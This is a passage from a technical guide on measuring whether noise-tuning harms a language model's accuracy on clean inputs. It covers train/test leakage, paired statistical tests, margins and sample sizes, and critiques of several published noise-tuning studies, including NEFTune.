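The evaluator should divide the original examples into training, development and test sets before making any perturbed copies. The development set is for choosing the learning rate, the strength of the training noise and the checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), while the test set is only for the reported scores.

Splitting the data after perturbing it puts copies of the same message in both the training and test sets. Suppose the company with the customer messages makes five noisy copies of each message, then randomly assigns 90% of all the copies to training and 10% to the test set. For any copy in the test set, the chance that all four other copies of the same message are also in the test set, leaving none in training, is about 1 in 10,000.

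This leak also biases the comparison between models. The clean-tuned control trains on no perturbed copies, so if noisy versions of the clean test messages get into the training data, only the noise-tuned model trains on them. If 10% of the test messages leak and that model gets all of them right, its true clean accuracy of 86% is measured as 87.4%, which makes its four-point deficit against the control look about a third smaller.

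Reusing the test set to pick a checkpoint has a similar effect. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, but for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 7% of the items. On 500 messages, the highest-scoring checkpoint will beat the average by about 1.3 points through luck. An evaluator who picks the best of ten noise-tuned checkpoints but uses the control's last one gives the noise-tuned model that advantage. Both models need the same selection rule, applied to the development set. Garg and Beck, for example, chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and then tested it on separate sequences.

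### Finding near-duplicates

Paraphrases, translations and lightly edited versions of a message can leak answers just as noisy copies do. The evaluator should therefore group related messages and keep each group on one side of the split.

A common way to find near-duplicates is to list every run of 13 consecutive words in each text and compare the lists. *INFUSER* (2026) flags two texts if at least 80% of the distinct runs found in either text appear in both. According to the paper, this catches near-verbatim copies but, by design, not paraphrases.

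The method also fails on noisy copies. A run of 13 five-letter words has 65 letters, so at a character error rate of only 1%, it stays intact with a probability of $0.99^{65}$, or 52%. A long message and its noisy copy then share about 35% of their runs, far below the 80% threshold. The search has to use the clean texts, or the program has to record which original each copy came from. The method also can't match messages shorter than 13 words, such as "I want to return the small lamp because the switch is broken", because they contain no 13-word runs.

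Comparing embeddings of whole texts can catch paraphrases. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) filters its training data this way, after finding that many public instruction datasets contain questions from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two common tests of chat models. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) removes the instruction templates before comparing word frequencies in its training and test data. This is sensible because identical instructions can make unrelated questions look alike.

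How much overlap a search finds depends on what counts as a match. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) examined a published dataset in which each item is a pair of sentences to be rated for similarity in a stated respect, called the condition. About 27% of the test sentences and 41% of the test conditions also appeared in training, but only 0.04% of the complete items did, so a search for complete duplicates would have missed almost all of this overlap.

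Overlap between held-out and fine-tuning data doesn't always inflate scores by as much as it seems to. In *Our Own Jev* (2026), 56 of 200 held-out sessions overlapped with the fine-tuning data, and the fine-tuned models scored between 1.5 and 3.8 points lower on the other 144 than on the full set. Memorization could explain this drop, but the overlapping sessions may simply have been easier. On one of the test's three questions, a model without this fine-tuning also scored higher on the overlapping sessions (83.9%) than on the rest (68.1%), and dropping the overlapping sessions lowers its score by 4.4 points. Scoring the base model, before any fine-tuning, on both subsets is an easy way to check for a difference in difficulty.

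*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) took a more direct approach by removing training instructions that resembled the test prompts and retraining the model. Its method still beat all the alternatives. The filter matched runs of characters, so it may have missed paraphrases, but retraining without the overlap is the most convincing test when feasible.

### Templated data makes an easy test

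Many fine-tuning datasets come from templates, such as "I want to return the [product] because the [part] is broken". A random split puts messages from the same template in both the training and held-out sets, even if no two messages are identical. A model can then score well by recognizing the template, and if both models score close to 100%, the test is unlikely to reveal a loss in accuracy.

The arithmetic sequences in Garg and Beck's study have this problem. Each is defined by a rule, a starting number and a step size. All four rules occur in both the training and test data, although no combination of start and step does. A test sequence can also lie entirely inside a longer training sequence, as when the test sequence starts at 110, the training sequence starts at 100, and both rise by 10. This probably happened often, because the training sequences were 150 numbers long, the shortest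 test sequences had 40, and the constant-increment rule alone had more than 10,000 training sequences. High clean accuracy on this test shows that the model can still continue familiar kinds of sequences, but is only weak evidence that it can continue new kinds.

Guo and Huang (2026) measured this kind of overlap between training and test data in *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs*. They trained a model to write quantum-computing programs with a structured plan in the prompt. In one family of 100 test problems, 80 had a signature (a problem identifier) that also appeared in the training data. Plans raised the share of programs with the right structure by 23 points over a control, but on the 20 problems outside the training data, the interval for the gain included zero. An interval from 20 problems can easily span 40 points, so it is unclear whether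 the gain carries over to new problems.

A random split can put messages from the same template in both the fine-tuning data and the test set, so a second test set can hold out whole templates, products or months of messages. The random split is still useful because it matches the fine-tuning data most closely, so it most directly checks whether the model kept what it learned. A model that passes on the random split but fails on new templates probably learned the templates rather than the task.

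### What a good clean score covers

A good clean score shows that the model has kept the skill it learned in fine-tuning, at least on ordinary inputs. It doesn't show that the model is robust, since the control may have the best clean score and still lose accuracy fastest as perturbation increases. It also doesn't show that the model can still do anything else.

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every task, so a model could keep sorting messages perfectly while getting worse at writing replies, following a requested format or answering in another language. The clean check would not detect this, because the held-out messages test only sorting.

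A broader benchmark adds little if a program uses the model only to choose one of twelve category labels. It becomes necessary when the same model also writes replies, when users can type any request, or when the developer releases the model for general use. It is also useful after fine-tuning with a high learning rate or on many examples, since both can move the weights further from their original values. The benchmark should cover the abilities the product needs, and the evaluator should run it on clean inputs first.

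### Three models, three comparisons

A complete check scores the base model, the clean-tuned control and the noise-tuned model on the same items. The table adds a broader benchmark to the company's invented results.

| Test | Base model (%) | Clean-tuned control (%) | Noise-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean customer messages | 55 | 90 | 86 |
| Messages with 20% of characters replaced | 30 | 60 | 72 |
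| Broader benchmark, clean | 70 | 64 | 63 |

On the broader benchmark, the noise-tuned model scores seven points below the base model. The control, which was fine-tuned without noise, scores six points below the base model, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the drop. As on the customer messages, only the comparison between the control and the noise-tuned model isolates the effect of the noise.

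For the comparison to work, the noise-tuned model and the control have to start from the same weights and train on the same examples for the same number of steps. If the noise-tuned model trains on each message once clean and once with typos, the control should train on the clean message twice. If the noise tuning starts from an already fine-tuned model, the control should also start from that model and continue training on clean text.

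Guo and Huang measured a gain of 27 points over an earlier checkpoint, but 23 over a control trained for the same number of additional steps without plans. By these estimates, the extra training alone accounted for about four points. Garg and Beck compared their noise-tuned models with the checkpoint they started from and describe no clean-tuned control. That checkpoint had already converged on clean sequences, so further clean training would probably have changed little, but the experiment doesn't test this.

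The scoring also has to be identical for the models being compared. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the same outputs went from 23.2% to 56.6% correct on school mathematics problems. If noise tuning changes how a model phrases its answers, a strict extraction rule could make a change in format look like a large loss of accuracy.

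### Deciding how much loss is acceptable

"No loss of accuracy" has to mean that any loss is smaller than a stated amount, the margin, because no finite test could establish a loss of exactly zero. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, a version with smaller or less precise weights, performs as well as its original. None came with a margin set in advance, and ten included no number. Work on noise tuning can be just as imprecise. Tao and colleagues describe clean accuracy as within a point of the control's, although their table contains losses of three and four points.

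The margin should come from the model's use. The company's noise-tuned model gains 12 points on garbled messages. If a share $q$ of messages is that garbled, the gain outweighs a clean loss of $m$ points only if

$$m < \frac{12\,q}{1-q}$$

If 5% of messages are garbled, the company should accept a loss of at most 0.6 points on the clean ones. Accepting a two-point loss makes sense only if at least one message in seven is garbled.

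Without such a reason, almost any result can be made to pass. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points to test whether models do equally well in both languages. Four models showed detectable differences of up to 4.8 points, but their results in the two languages still counted as practically equivalent. A ten-point margin may be reasonable for that comparison, where it matched the width of the benchmark's difficulty bands, but it would be far too wide for the company.

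The evaluator also has to fix the margin before seeing the results. *PRISM* (2026) reports its test against a seven-point margin as exploratory because a reviewer suggested that margin after the main results were in. Another option is to report the smallest margin the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different quantity, so that readers can apply their own standard.

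### The paired difference

The noise-tuned model and the control answer the same items, so the evaluator can compare them item by item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this whenever two models share a test. For item $i$, let $d_i$ be the noise-tuned model's score minus the control's. The average difference and its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample of items to another, are

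$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

When every answer is either right or wrong, only the items on which the models differ matter. If $b$ items go from right under the control to wrong under the noise-tuned model, and $c$ go from wrong to right, the formulas become

$$\bar d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

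Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 30 change from wrong to right. Accuracy changes by $-10/1{,}000$, or −1.0 point. The standard error is $\sqrt{69.9}/1{,}000$, or 0.84 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about −2.6 to +0.6 points.

The interval includes zero and extends below −2, so this result neither shows that noise tuning lowered accuracy nor rules out a loss of two points. Reporting it as "no significant loss" would be true but misleading. For claims of this kind, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) requires the whole 95% interval to lie above the negative margin. With a two-point margin, the possible outcomes are as follows.

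| 95% interval for the change, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −1.5 to +0.9 | No loss as large as two points |
| −1.8 to −0.2 | A real loss, but smaller than two points |
| −2.6 to +0.6 | Undecided |
| −3.4 to −0.6 | A real loss, perhaps larger than two points |
| −5.0 to −2.4 | A loss larger than two points |

Ignoring the pairing would make the estimate much less precise. If the control scored 90% and the noise-tuned model 89%, treating their results as separate samples would give the difference a standard error of 1.37 points and an interval from −3.7 to +1.7 points.

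The company's noise-tuned model sorted 20 fewer of the 500 clean messages correctly. If 45 answers became wrong and 25 became right, the same calculation gives an interval from −7.3 to −0.7 percentage points. The loss is probably real, but it could still be smaller than the two points the company was willing to accept.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends the exact one-sided McNemar test, which gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 if changes in both directions were equally likely. Here that probability is about 14%, so the test detects no significant loss. The test is good for detecting damage, but a non-significant result doesn't show that the model is undamaged.

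### How many items the check needs

The number of items depends on how often the two models differ, not on how hard the test is. If they differ on a share $p_d$ of items, the true loss is zero and the margin is $m$, Singh's formula for the required number is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d$$

The constants correspond to a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a loss as large as the margin and an 80% chance of passing when there is no loss. The evaluator then checks the lower end of a 90% interval, which makes the test slightly easier to pass than a 95% interval would.

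| Items on which the models differ | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,855 | 464 | 207 |
| 7% | 4,328 | 1,082 | 481 |
| 14% | 8,656 | 2,164 | 962 |

Singh applies the formula to claims that two models are equivalent, meaning that neither is better than the other by more than the margin. The chance of passing is then only 60%, because the estimate has a 20% chance of missing the margin on each side. The 80% is correct for the clean check, which only tests for a loss of accuracy.

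In the example with 1,000 items, the models differed on 7%, so the test was slightly too small even if the true loss was zero. If noise tuning lowers accuracy by one point, the test has to distinguish a loss of one point from a loss of two, which takes about 4,300 items. The company's two models differed on 70 of 500 clean messages, or 14%, so with 5% of messages garbled and a margin of 0.6 points, the company would need around 24,000 clean messages. A company with only 500 labeled messages can't establish that the loss is below 0.6 points and should report the interval instead.

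The evaluator can estimate $p_d$ on the development set. Singh's values come from compressed models, which may differ less from their originals than two separately fine-tuned models differ from each other. Models with equal accuracy can still get different items right, as happened in 128 of 145 comparisons with identical accuracy. The report should therefore give both counts of changed items, such as the 40 and the 30, along with the net change.

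These formulas assume that the items are independent. If the 1,000 items are really 200 messages in five paraphrases each, the models may differ on all five versions of a message or on none. Miller's correction adds up the differences within each group $g$ before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

In the extreme case where all five versions always behave alike, the standard error rises from 0.84 to 1.87 points and the interval widens to between −4.7 and +2.7. Miller found that grouping tripled the standard error of a single model's score on one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, which serves the same purpose. Neither method covers the variation between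 training runs, and measuring that variation requires training each model more than once.

Testing all three pairs of models makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends correcting for this as well as pairing the items, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) implements both. The simplest approach is to choose control versus noise-tuned model as the main comparison before running the test, and to treat comparisons with the base model as background.

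## Training on perturbed inputs and what it costs on clean ones

A developer who noise-tunes a model has to choose how strongly to perturb training inputs and how many of them to perturb. Two recent studies, one varying the strength and the other the number of perturbed inputs, found very different losses in performance on clean inputs.

### Raising the training strength

Garg and Beck mainly used a model with four million parameters, which they had already trained on clean arithmetic sequences. They fine-tuned a separate copy at each of five corruption rates, replacing 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the numbers with zeros. They trained each copy to predict the original numbers, apparently without any clean sequences in the fine-tuning data.

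| Numbers corrupted in fine-tuning | Accuracy on clean sequences | Tolerance of corruption |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 99.9% | Accuracy falls to half at 40% corruption |
| 50% | 99.7% | Accuracy falls to half at 90% corruption |
| 70% | 92.2% | Smaller gain than at 50% |
| 90% | 60.0% | Smaller gain than at 50% |

Training at 50% corruption gave the best combination of clean accuracy and robustness. Compared with that, training at higher corruption levels made the model both worse on clean sequences and less robust. Stronger training noise therefore doesn't always increase robustness.

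The 90% in the table is also the strongest corruption tested, so the model may tolerate more. The clean scores must be averages over several test conditions, because a single set of 100 sequences can only produce whole percentages. If they cover all four kinds of sequence at all six lengths, they are based on 2,400 sequences, and the model trained at 50% made about five more errors than the base model. Those errors could be spread across many conditions, or they could all come from one kind of sequence at one length, where accuracy would be five points lower.

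The same corruption rate was also harsher in testing than in training. At 90% corruption, the 150-number training sequences kept 15 numbers intact, but the shortest test sequences, with 40 numbers, kept only four. However, the test never corrupted the last number before the answer, while in fine-tuning the model often had to continue from a zero. A developer who uses the 50% setting for another task is also relying on these details.

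The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on corrupted English text. No single training rate was best. The model improved most clearly on questions about a passage and under misspelling, word replacement and word deletion. Gains on multiple-choice science and commonsense questions were smaller and depended on the type of corruption. Irrelevant sentences had barely hurt the original model, so training had little room to improve its performance there.

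### Raising the coverage

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) kept the strength of each perturbation roughly constant and varied how many training examples they perturbed. They combined three instruction datasets, with 122,806 examples in total, and perturbed the instruction in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. The perturbations were deleting common function words, and shuffling, deleting, replacing, inserting or misspelling about a quarter of the words. They left the rest of the prompt and the response unchanged.

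They fine-tuned four base models, Qwen-2.5 (7B and 72B) and Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B), and then perturbed the test instructions at the same five levels of coverage. The tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; Big-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

When only coverage varies, average accuracy should fall on a straight line between the score on clean inputs and the score with every input perturbed. The table compares this line with the reported scores for the smaller Qwen model after fine-tuning on clean instructions.

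| Test instructions perturbed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, reported | 74.3 | 73.0 | 71.7 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| MMLU, straight line | 74.3 | 73.0 | 71.6 | 70.3 | 68.9 |
| BBH, reported | 66.8 | 62.7 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 50.6 |
| BBH, straight line | 66.8 | 62.8 | 58.7 | 54.7 | 50.6 |

The largest gap is 0.4 points, so the three middle columns add almost no evidence about robustness beyond what the outer two provide.

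Extending the trend in a model's scores on perturbed inputs back to zero perturbation can help reveal an error in its clean score. The smaller Llama model, fine-tuned on clean instructions, scored 63.0% on clean BBH prompts and 63.4% when a quarter of the instructions were perturbed. Its four scores on perturbed test sets lie close to a line that would reach about 65.7% at zero perturbation, so the clean score looks nearly three points too low. The version fine-tuned on fully perturbed instructions scored 66.2% on clean prompts, which is 3.2 points above the clean-tuned model's measured score but only about half a point above the estimate from the line.

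### Gains over the base model and over the control

Alajrami and colleagues illustrate the benefit of noise tuning with the smaller Qwen model. On MMLU with 75% of the instructions perturbed, the noise-tuned model scored 70.5%, half a point above the untuned base model. The clean-tuned control scored 70.2%, only 0.3 points below the noise-tuned model, and each tuned model's score had a standard deviation of 0.4 or 0.5 points over three runs.

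Those deviations probably reflect differences in the perturbations drawn for the three test runs, not in the fine-tuning, because they are zero for every model on clean MMLU questions. If all models were tested on the same perturbations, the difference of 0.3 may be more precise than the deviations suggest. But retraining with a different random seed could easily shift either model's score by that much, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

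The choice of comparison matters far more in other rows. The next table gives scores with every test instruction perturbed, for noise-tuned models that were trained on fully perturbed instructions.

| Model and test | Base model | Clean-tuned control | Noise-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, MMLU | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-70B, MMLU | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-7B, BBH with written reasoning | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
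| Qwen-7B, BBH without written reasoning | 14.5 | 43.2 | 42.1 |

Noise tuning raised Llama-70B's score 4.3 points above the base model's, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 2.9 of them. On BBH without written reasoning, the noise-tuned model scored 28 points above the base model, but the control scored slightly higher still. With written reasoning, clean fine-tuning instead lowered Qwen's score under noise by 4.3 points, and noise tuning recovered only 3.2 of them. That recovery is a real benefit for a developer who has to fine-tune anyway, but one who could use the base model has no reason to use either kind of fine-tuning.

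On clean prompts, these four noise-tuned scores were all within half a point of the control's, even though the training used only perturbed instructions. Training only on perturbed inputs lowered the arithmetic model's clean score by up to 40 points. The most likely explanation for the difference is that an instruction is only part of the prompt. A training example with the instruction "Translate sentence French" still contains an English sentence and a French answer, so the task remains obvious.

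A smaller experiment fits this explanation. Alajrami and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on one of the datasets with all the words of every instruction shuffled. On clean prompts it scored 62.3% on BBH and 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 60.9% and 56.0% for a control trained on intact instructions. The differences make a large loss unlikely, but they are about the size of the standard deviations, so they don't show an improvement.

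### An unexplained row

The GSM8K scores don't follow the straight line at all. For the untuned smaller Qwen model, they are as follows.

| Test instructions perturbed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 79.9 | 12.5 | 22.9 | 33.0 | 42.7 |
| Straight line | 79.9 | 70.6 | 61.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| 42.7% of the perturbed questions, none of the others | 0.0 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 32.0 | 42.7 |

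Perturbing a quarter of the questions appears to lower the score by 67 points, and perturbing more of them appears to raise it. The other three models show the same pattern, with and without written reasoning, and the paper doesn't discuss it. No model could behave this way if the program scored each question separately, because three quarters of the questions in the second column are identical to those in the first.

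The last row of the table suggests that the scoring program may have counted correct answers only on the perturbed questions but divided by the size of the whole test set. That error would produce scores one to two points lower than those reported. The difference would appear if the unperturbed questions scored between 2% and 4% instead of 80%, which might happen if the program compared them with the wrong reference answers.

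All of this is inferred from the numbers. Anyone who wants to use the GSM8K results should first check the scoring in the code that Alajrami and colleagues released. Until then, the three middle columns are unusable, and the 42.7% should be treated with some caution because the same program produced it. The paper's suggestion that smaller models do better on GSM8K with less training noise is based on differences of a few tenths of a point within those columns.

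### Gains that appear only under heavy noise

Tao and colleagues perturbed characters instead of words, tested at several strengths, and compared each noise-tuned model with a control fine-tuned on clean text. They fine-tuned all the weights of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. For one with 7 billion, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here about 0.5% of the total. The models sorted news articles into four topics and judged whether film reviews were positive. The table shows the noise-tuned model's accuracy minus the control's, in percentage points.

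| Characters replaced in testing | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news topics | +1 | −3 | +2 | +6 | +5 | +13 |
| 1.5B, film reviews | −3 | −2 | −2 | −5 | −3 | +5 |
| 7B, news topics | −4 | −5 | −3 | −6 | −5 | +5 |
| 7B, film reviews | 0 | +1 | +5 | +2 | +6 | +19 |

The paper's main text reports the 13-point and 19-point gains and describes clean accuracy as preserved. Only the results for the larger model on film reviews fully match that description, with gains at every noise rate and no loss of clean accuracy. In two of the four rows, noise tuning lowered accuracy on clean text and at every noise rate up to 20%, and raised it only at 30%. At that rate, 83% of five-letter words contain an error, far more than most users would produce.

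On news topics, the larger model loses four points on clean articles after training on perturbed inputs and gains five on articles with 30% perturbation. The loss and gain balance when 44% of the articles are that badly damaged. A newsroom with that many damaged articles would do better to fix the scanner than to train the model on perturbed inputs.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The smaller model's control scored 79% on film reviews at 10% noise and 81% at 15%, and the extra typos are unlikely to have helped it. Chance is a less likely explanation for the two rows in which the control led at every noise rate up to 20%, since it would have to account for all ten results. Those results aren't independent, though, because each row compares the same two models throughout, so settling the question would take repeated training runs.

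In a separate experiment, the team continued training a panel of language models on noisy text and measured how much noise changed their next-token probabilities. Training on character noise lowered the average divergence under 10% character noise from 0.30 to 0.17, and training on word deletion also lowered it to 0.17. If the gain came from learning to read misspelt words, training on misspelt words should have helped more. The equal gains suggest a less specific cause, such as adaptation to the kind of text in the test or outputs that depend less on the input. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the panels differed (nine models for character noise and six for word noise) and the baseline appears to be the models before this training. A control trained on the same text without noise could help separate them.

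### NEFTune and the question of overfitting

NEFTune (Jain et al., 2023) adds noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning to improve a model's answers to clean prompts. Its results are still a common reason to expect that noise will improve a model without drawbacks.

The main measure was AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003. LLaMA-2-7B won 29.79% of the comparisons when fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset without noise and 64.69% when fine-tuned with it. Averaged over four datasets, its win rate rose from 57.71% to 72.80%. Scores on four standard multiple-choice benchmarks hardly changed.

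The size of the gain depended heavily on the judge. The Alpaca-trained model improved by 35 points with GPT-4 as the judge, but by only 14 (from 48.26% to 62.55%) with ChatGPT. The researchers also compared 140 pairs of answers themselves. Excluding draws, they preferred the noise-trained model in 74.6% of cases, whereas its win score was 92.8% when GPT-4 was used to compare the two models' answers directly.

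Answer length probably explains part of this. Noise tuning raised the Alpaca-trained model's average answer length from 375 to 1,062 characters, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-1, an earlier model.

| Model and setting | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge (%) | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.36 | 375 |
| The same model, prevented from stopping early | 38.58 | 1,111 |
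| The same model, asked for long and comprehensive answers | 48.01 | 621 |
| Fine-tuning with noise | 61.99 | 1,058 |

The conclusion that length alone can't account for the gain is fair but limited, because forcing a model to keep writing after it has finished is a poor imitation of a good long answer. Asking for longer answers recovered more than half of the gain while adding only about a third of the extra length. A cleaner test would compare answers of equal length from both models.

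The researchers' explanation is that noise reduces overfitting, so the model learns less of the exact wording of its training data. To support this, they measured both models' loss without noise. The noise-trained model's loss was clearly higher on Alpaca, which both models had trained on, and slightly lower on another dataset, Evol-Instruct.

The models were trained on the Alpaca examples used in one measurement, and the Evol-Instruct examples used in the other come from a different source, in which ChatGPT had rewritten Alpaca's instructions to make them more complex. A higher loss on the training examples could mean that the noise-trained model memorized less or that it learned the task less well. Measuring the loss on Alpaca examples kept out of training would distinguish the two. If the ordinary model did worse than the noise-trained model on those examples, it had overfitted, and if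 it did better, noise had made the model worse in a way that the Evol-Instruct results didn't show.

A smaller problem was that the team chose the noise level using AlpacaEval itself, with ChatGPT as judge. They tried three levels and reported the best one. Scores for the Alpaca-trained model ranged from 61.18% to 62.55% across the three levels, so picking the best could have added little more than a percentage point.

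NEFTune's results are weak evidence that training with mild embedding noise can leave scores on knowledge benchmarks intact. The noise was very mild by one measure. At every level used in training, each noised embedding in 5,200 Alpaca examples stayed closest to its original token, so the model could in principle still identify every word. The results are not evidence that embedding noise makes a model robust, because none of these experiments tested perturbed inputs.

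### When noise should cost clean accuracy

Alajrami and colleagues explain clean gains with a 1995 result by the machine-learning researcher Chris Bishop, who showed that training with noise acts as regularization, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. A model with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose the model predicts $y$ as $wx$, and training adds noise $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to each input. The average squared error is then

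$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] = (wx-y)^2 + \sigma^2 w^2$$

Adding the noise has the same effect as penalizing large weights while training on clean inputs. If the true relation is $y = x$, the inputs have an average square of 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the best weight under noise is $1/(1+0.25)$, or 0.8. Using this weight instead of the correct weight of 1 lowers the error on noisy inputs from 0.25 to 0.20 but raises the error on clean inputs from 0 to 0.04.

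This trade-off assumes that clean training finds the correct weight. With little data, the estimate might be 1.3, and noise would shrink it to 1.04, which is better on clean inputs too. In this example, shrinking improves clean accuracy on average if the estimate is typically off by more than a third, and reduces it if the error is typically smaller. Noise tuning is therefore more likely to improve clean accuracy when the dataset is small or training runs long enough to overfit, and more likely to reduce it when the control has learned the task well.

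Lost information is another possible cause. Suppose a share $q$ of the training inputs is perturbed. For a text $t$, the most accurate answer over the training mixture is the label $y$ that maximizes

$$(1-q)\,p_{\text{clean}}(t,y) + q\,p_{\text{pert}}(t,y)$$

where $p_{\text{clean}}$ and $p_{\text{pert}}$ are the probabilities that a clean or a perturbed example has that text and that label. The two terms compete only if the same text can arise in both ways with different labels. A typo can turn "lost card", a security matter, into "last card", which could be a question about stock. If two in 10,000 clean messages are genuine questions about a last card, six in 10,000 perturbed ones are garbled reports of a lost card, and half the training messages are perturbed, the best single answer is "security". The model then gets every genuine question about the last card wrong.

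In this example, the clean loss is two messages in 10,000. For collisions to lower clean accuracy by one percentage point, one clean message in a hundred would have to look more like a damaged message from another category than a clean message from its own. Light typos rarely cause this in messages of ordinary length, so collisions probably don't explain the losses of three and four points that Tao and colleagues measured. Collisions are more likely with very short inputs and with perturbations that replace whole words.

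At full coverage ($q = 1$), the formula's clean term disappears, so training no longer rewards correct answers on clean texts. The model's clean accuracy then depends on what it retains from earlier training and how well what it learned on damaged inputs carries over to clean ones. The arithmetic models were trained this way. Garg and Beck also chose each model's checkpoint by its loss on validation sequences corrupted at the training rate, so nothing in the procedure would have prevented a decline on clean sequences.

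Strong corruption made many of their training examples unanswerable as well. To continue a sequence with a constant step, a model needs at least two intact numbers. On average, the second one appears at position 4 when half the numbers are zeros and at position 20 when 90% are. Before that, the model can only guess, and training rewards it for guessing numbers that are common overall.

Limited capacity could make all of this worse, because a small model may not be able to learn separate procedures for clean and perturbed inputs. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that their larger models benefited more from noise tuning, but their table only partly supports this. When every MMLU instruction was perturbed, Llama-70B trained on fully perturbed instructions scored 1.4 points higher than its control, while the slightly larger Qwen-72B scored 0.1 points higher.

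### Telling damaged inputs from clean ones

A model that recognizes damaged inputs should be able to avoid the trade-off by changing its behavior only on those inputs. In the one-weight example, it would use a weight of 1 for clean inputs and 0.8 for noisy ones, and lose nothing on either.

Garg and Beck measured how well a simple classifier could distinguish corrupted inputs from clean ones using a model's hidden states. They report the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random corrupted input higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the arithmetic model, the AUC was about 0.97 at every layer when zeros replaced the numbers. When other numbers from the sequence's range replaced them, it was 0.60 at the first layer and about 0.80 at the last. For the five pretrained language models, the AUC on science questions was between about 0.95 and 1.00.

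The arithmetic model could therefore have distinguished zero-filled sequences from clean ones almost perfectly, yet its copies trained at 70% and 90% still lost 8 and 40 points, respectively, on clean sequences. A detectable difference is evidently not enough to protect clean accuracy. But this doesn't refute the argument, because these copies trained only on corrupted sequences, so nothing in training rewarded keeping a separate procedure for clean ones. The classifier also shows only that the hidden states contain the information needed to tell the two apart, not that the model uses it.

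Fine-tuning on an equal mixture of clean sequences and sequences with 90% zeros would directly test why clean accuracy drops. If clean accuracy stayed near 99.9%, the lack of clean training examples would explain most of the drop. If it still fell well below that, limited capacity would be the more plausible cause.

The results from Tao and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the argument. The researchers corrupted only a fraction of the training inputs, and a model with seven billion parameters should recognize random character noise easily, but it still lost four points on clean news articles. Perhaps it needed more training on clean examples, the LoRA weights were too few to hold two procedures, or part of the drop was chance.

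A developer can also keep both the control and the noise-tuned model and use a detector to send each input to the one that suits it. With a perfect detector, the invented company would get the control's 90% on clean messages and the noise-tuned model's 72% on garbled ones. If the detector misdirected 5% of each kind of message at random, the scores would be 89.8% and 71.4%. The company would have to maintain two models, but a count of words missing from a dictionary might be a good enough detector.

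### Choosing a training strength

To choose a model, the developer can fine-tune one at each of several training strengths and plot each model's clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy at a chosen test strength on the vertical axis. The clean-tuned control is the reference point. Suppose the company does this on its development set, and that its earlier noise-tuned model is the one trained with 20% of the characters replaced.

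| Characters replaced in training | 0% (control) | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 90 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 86 | 79 |
| Accuracy with 20% of characters replaced (%) | 60 | 65 | 69 | 72 | 71 |

The model trained at 40% is below and to the left of the one trained at 20%, so it is worse on both measures and the company can discard it. The arithmetic model trained at 70% corruption would also be discarded, because the one trained at 50% had better clean accuracy and greater tolerance. Each of the company's other four models is the best choice for some mix of messages.

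If a share $q$ of messages is garbled, a model's expected accuracy is again $(1-q)A_0 + qA_s$, where $A_0$ and $A_s$ are its two scores on the chart. Models with equal expected accuracy therefore lie on a line with slope $-(1-q)/q$, and the best model lies on the highest such line.

| Share of garbled messages | Best training strength |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | 0% (control) |
| 9% to 20% | 5% |
| 20% to 45% | 10% |
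| Above 45% | 20% |

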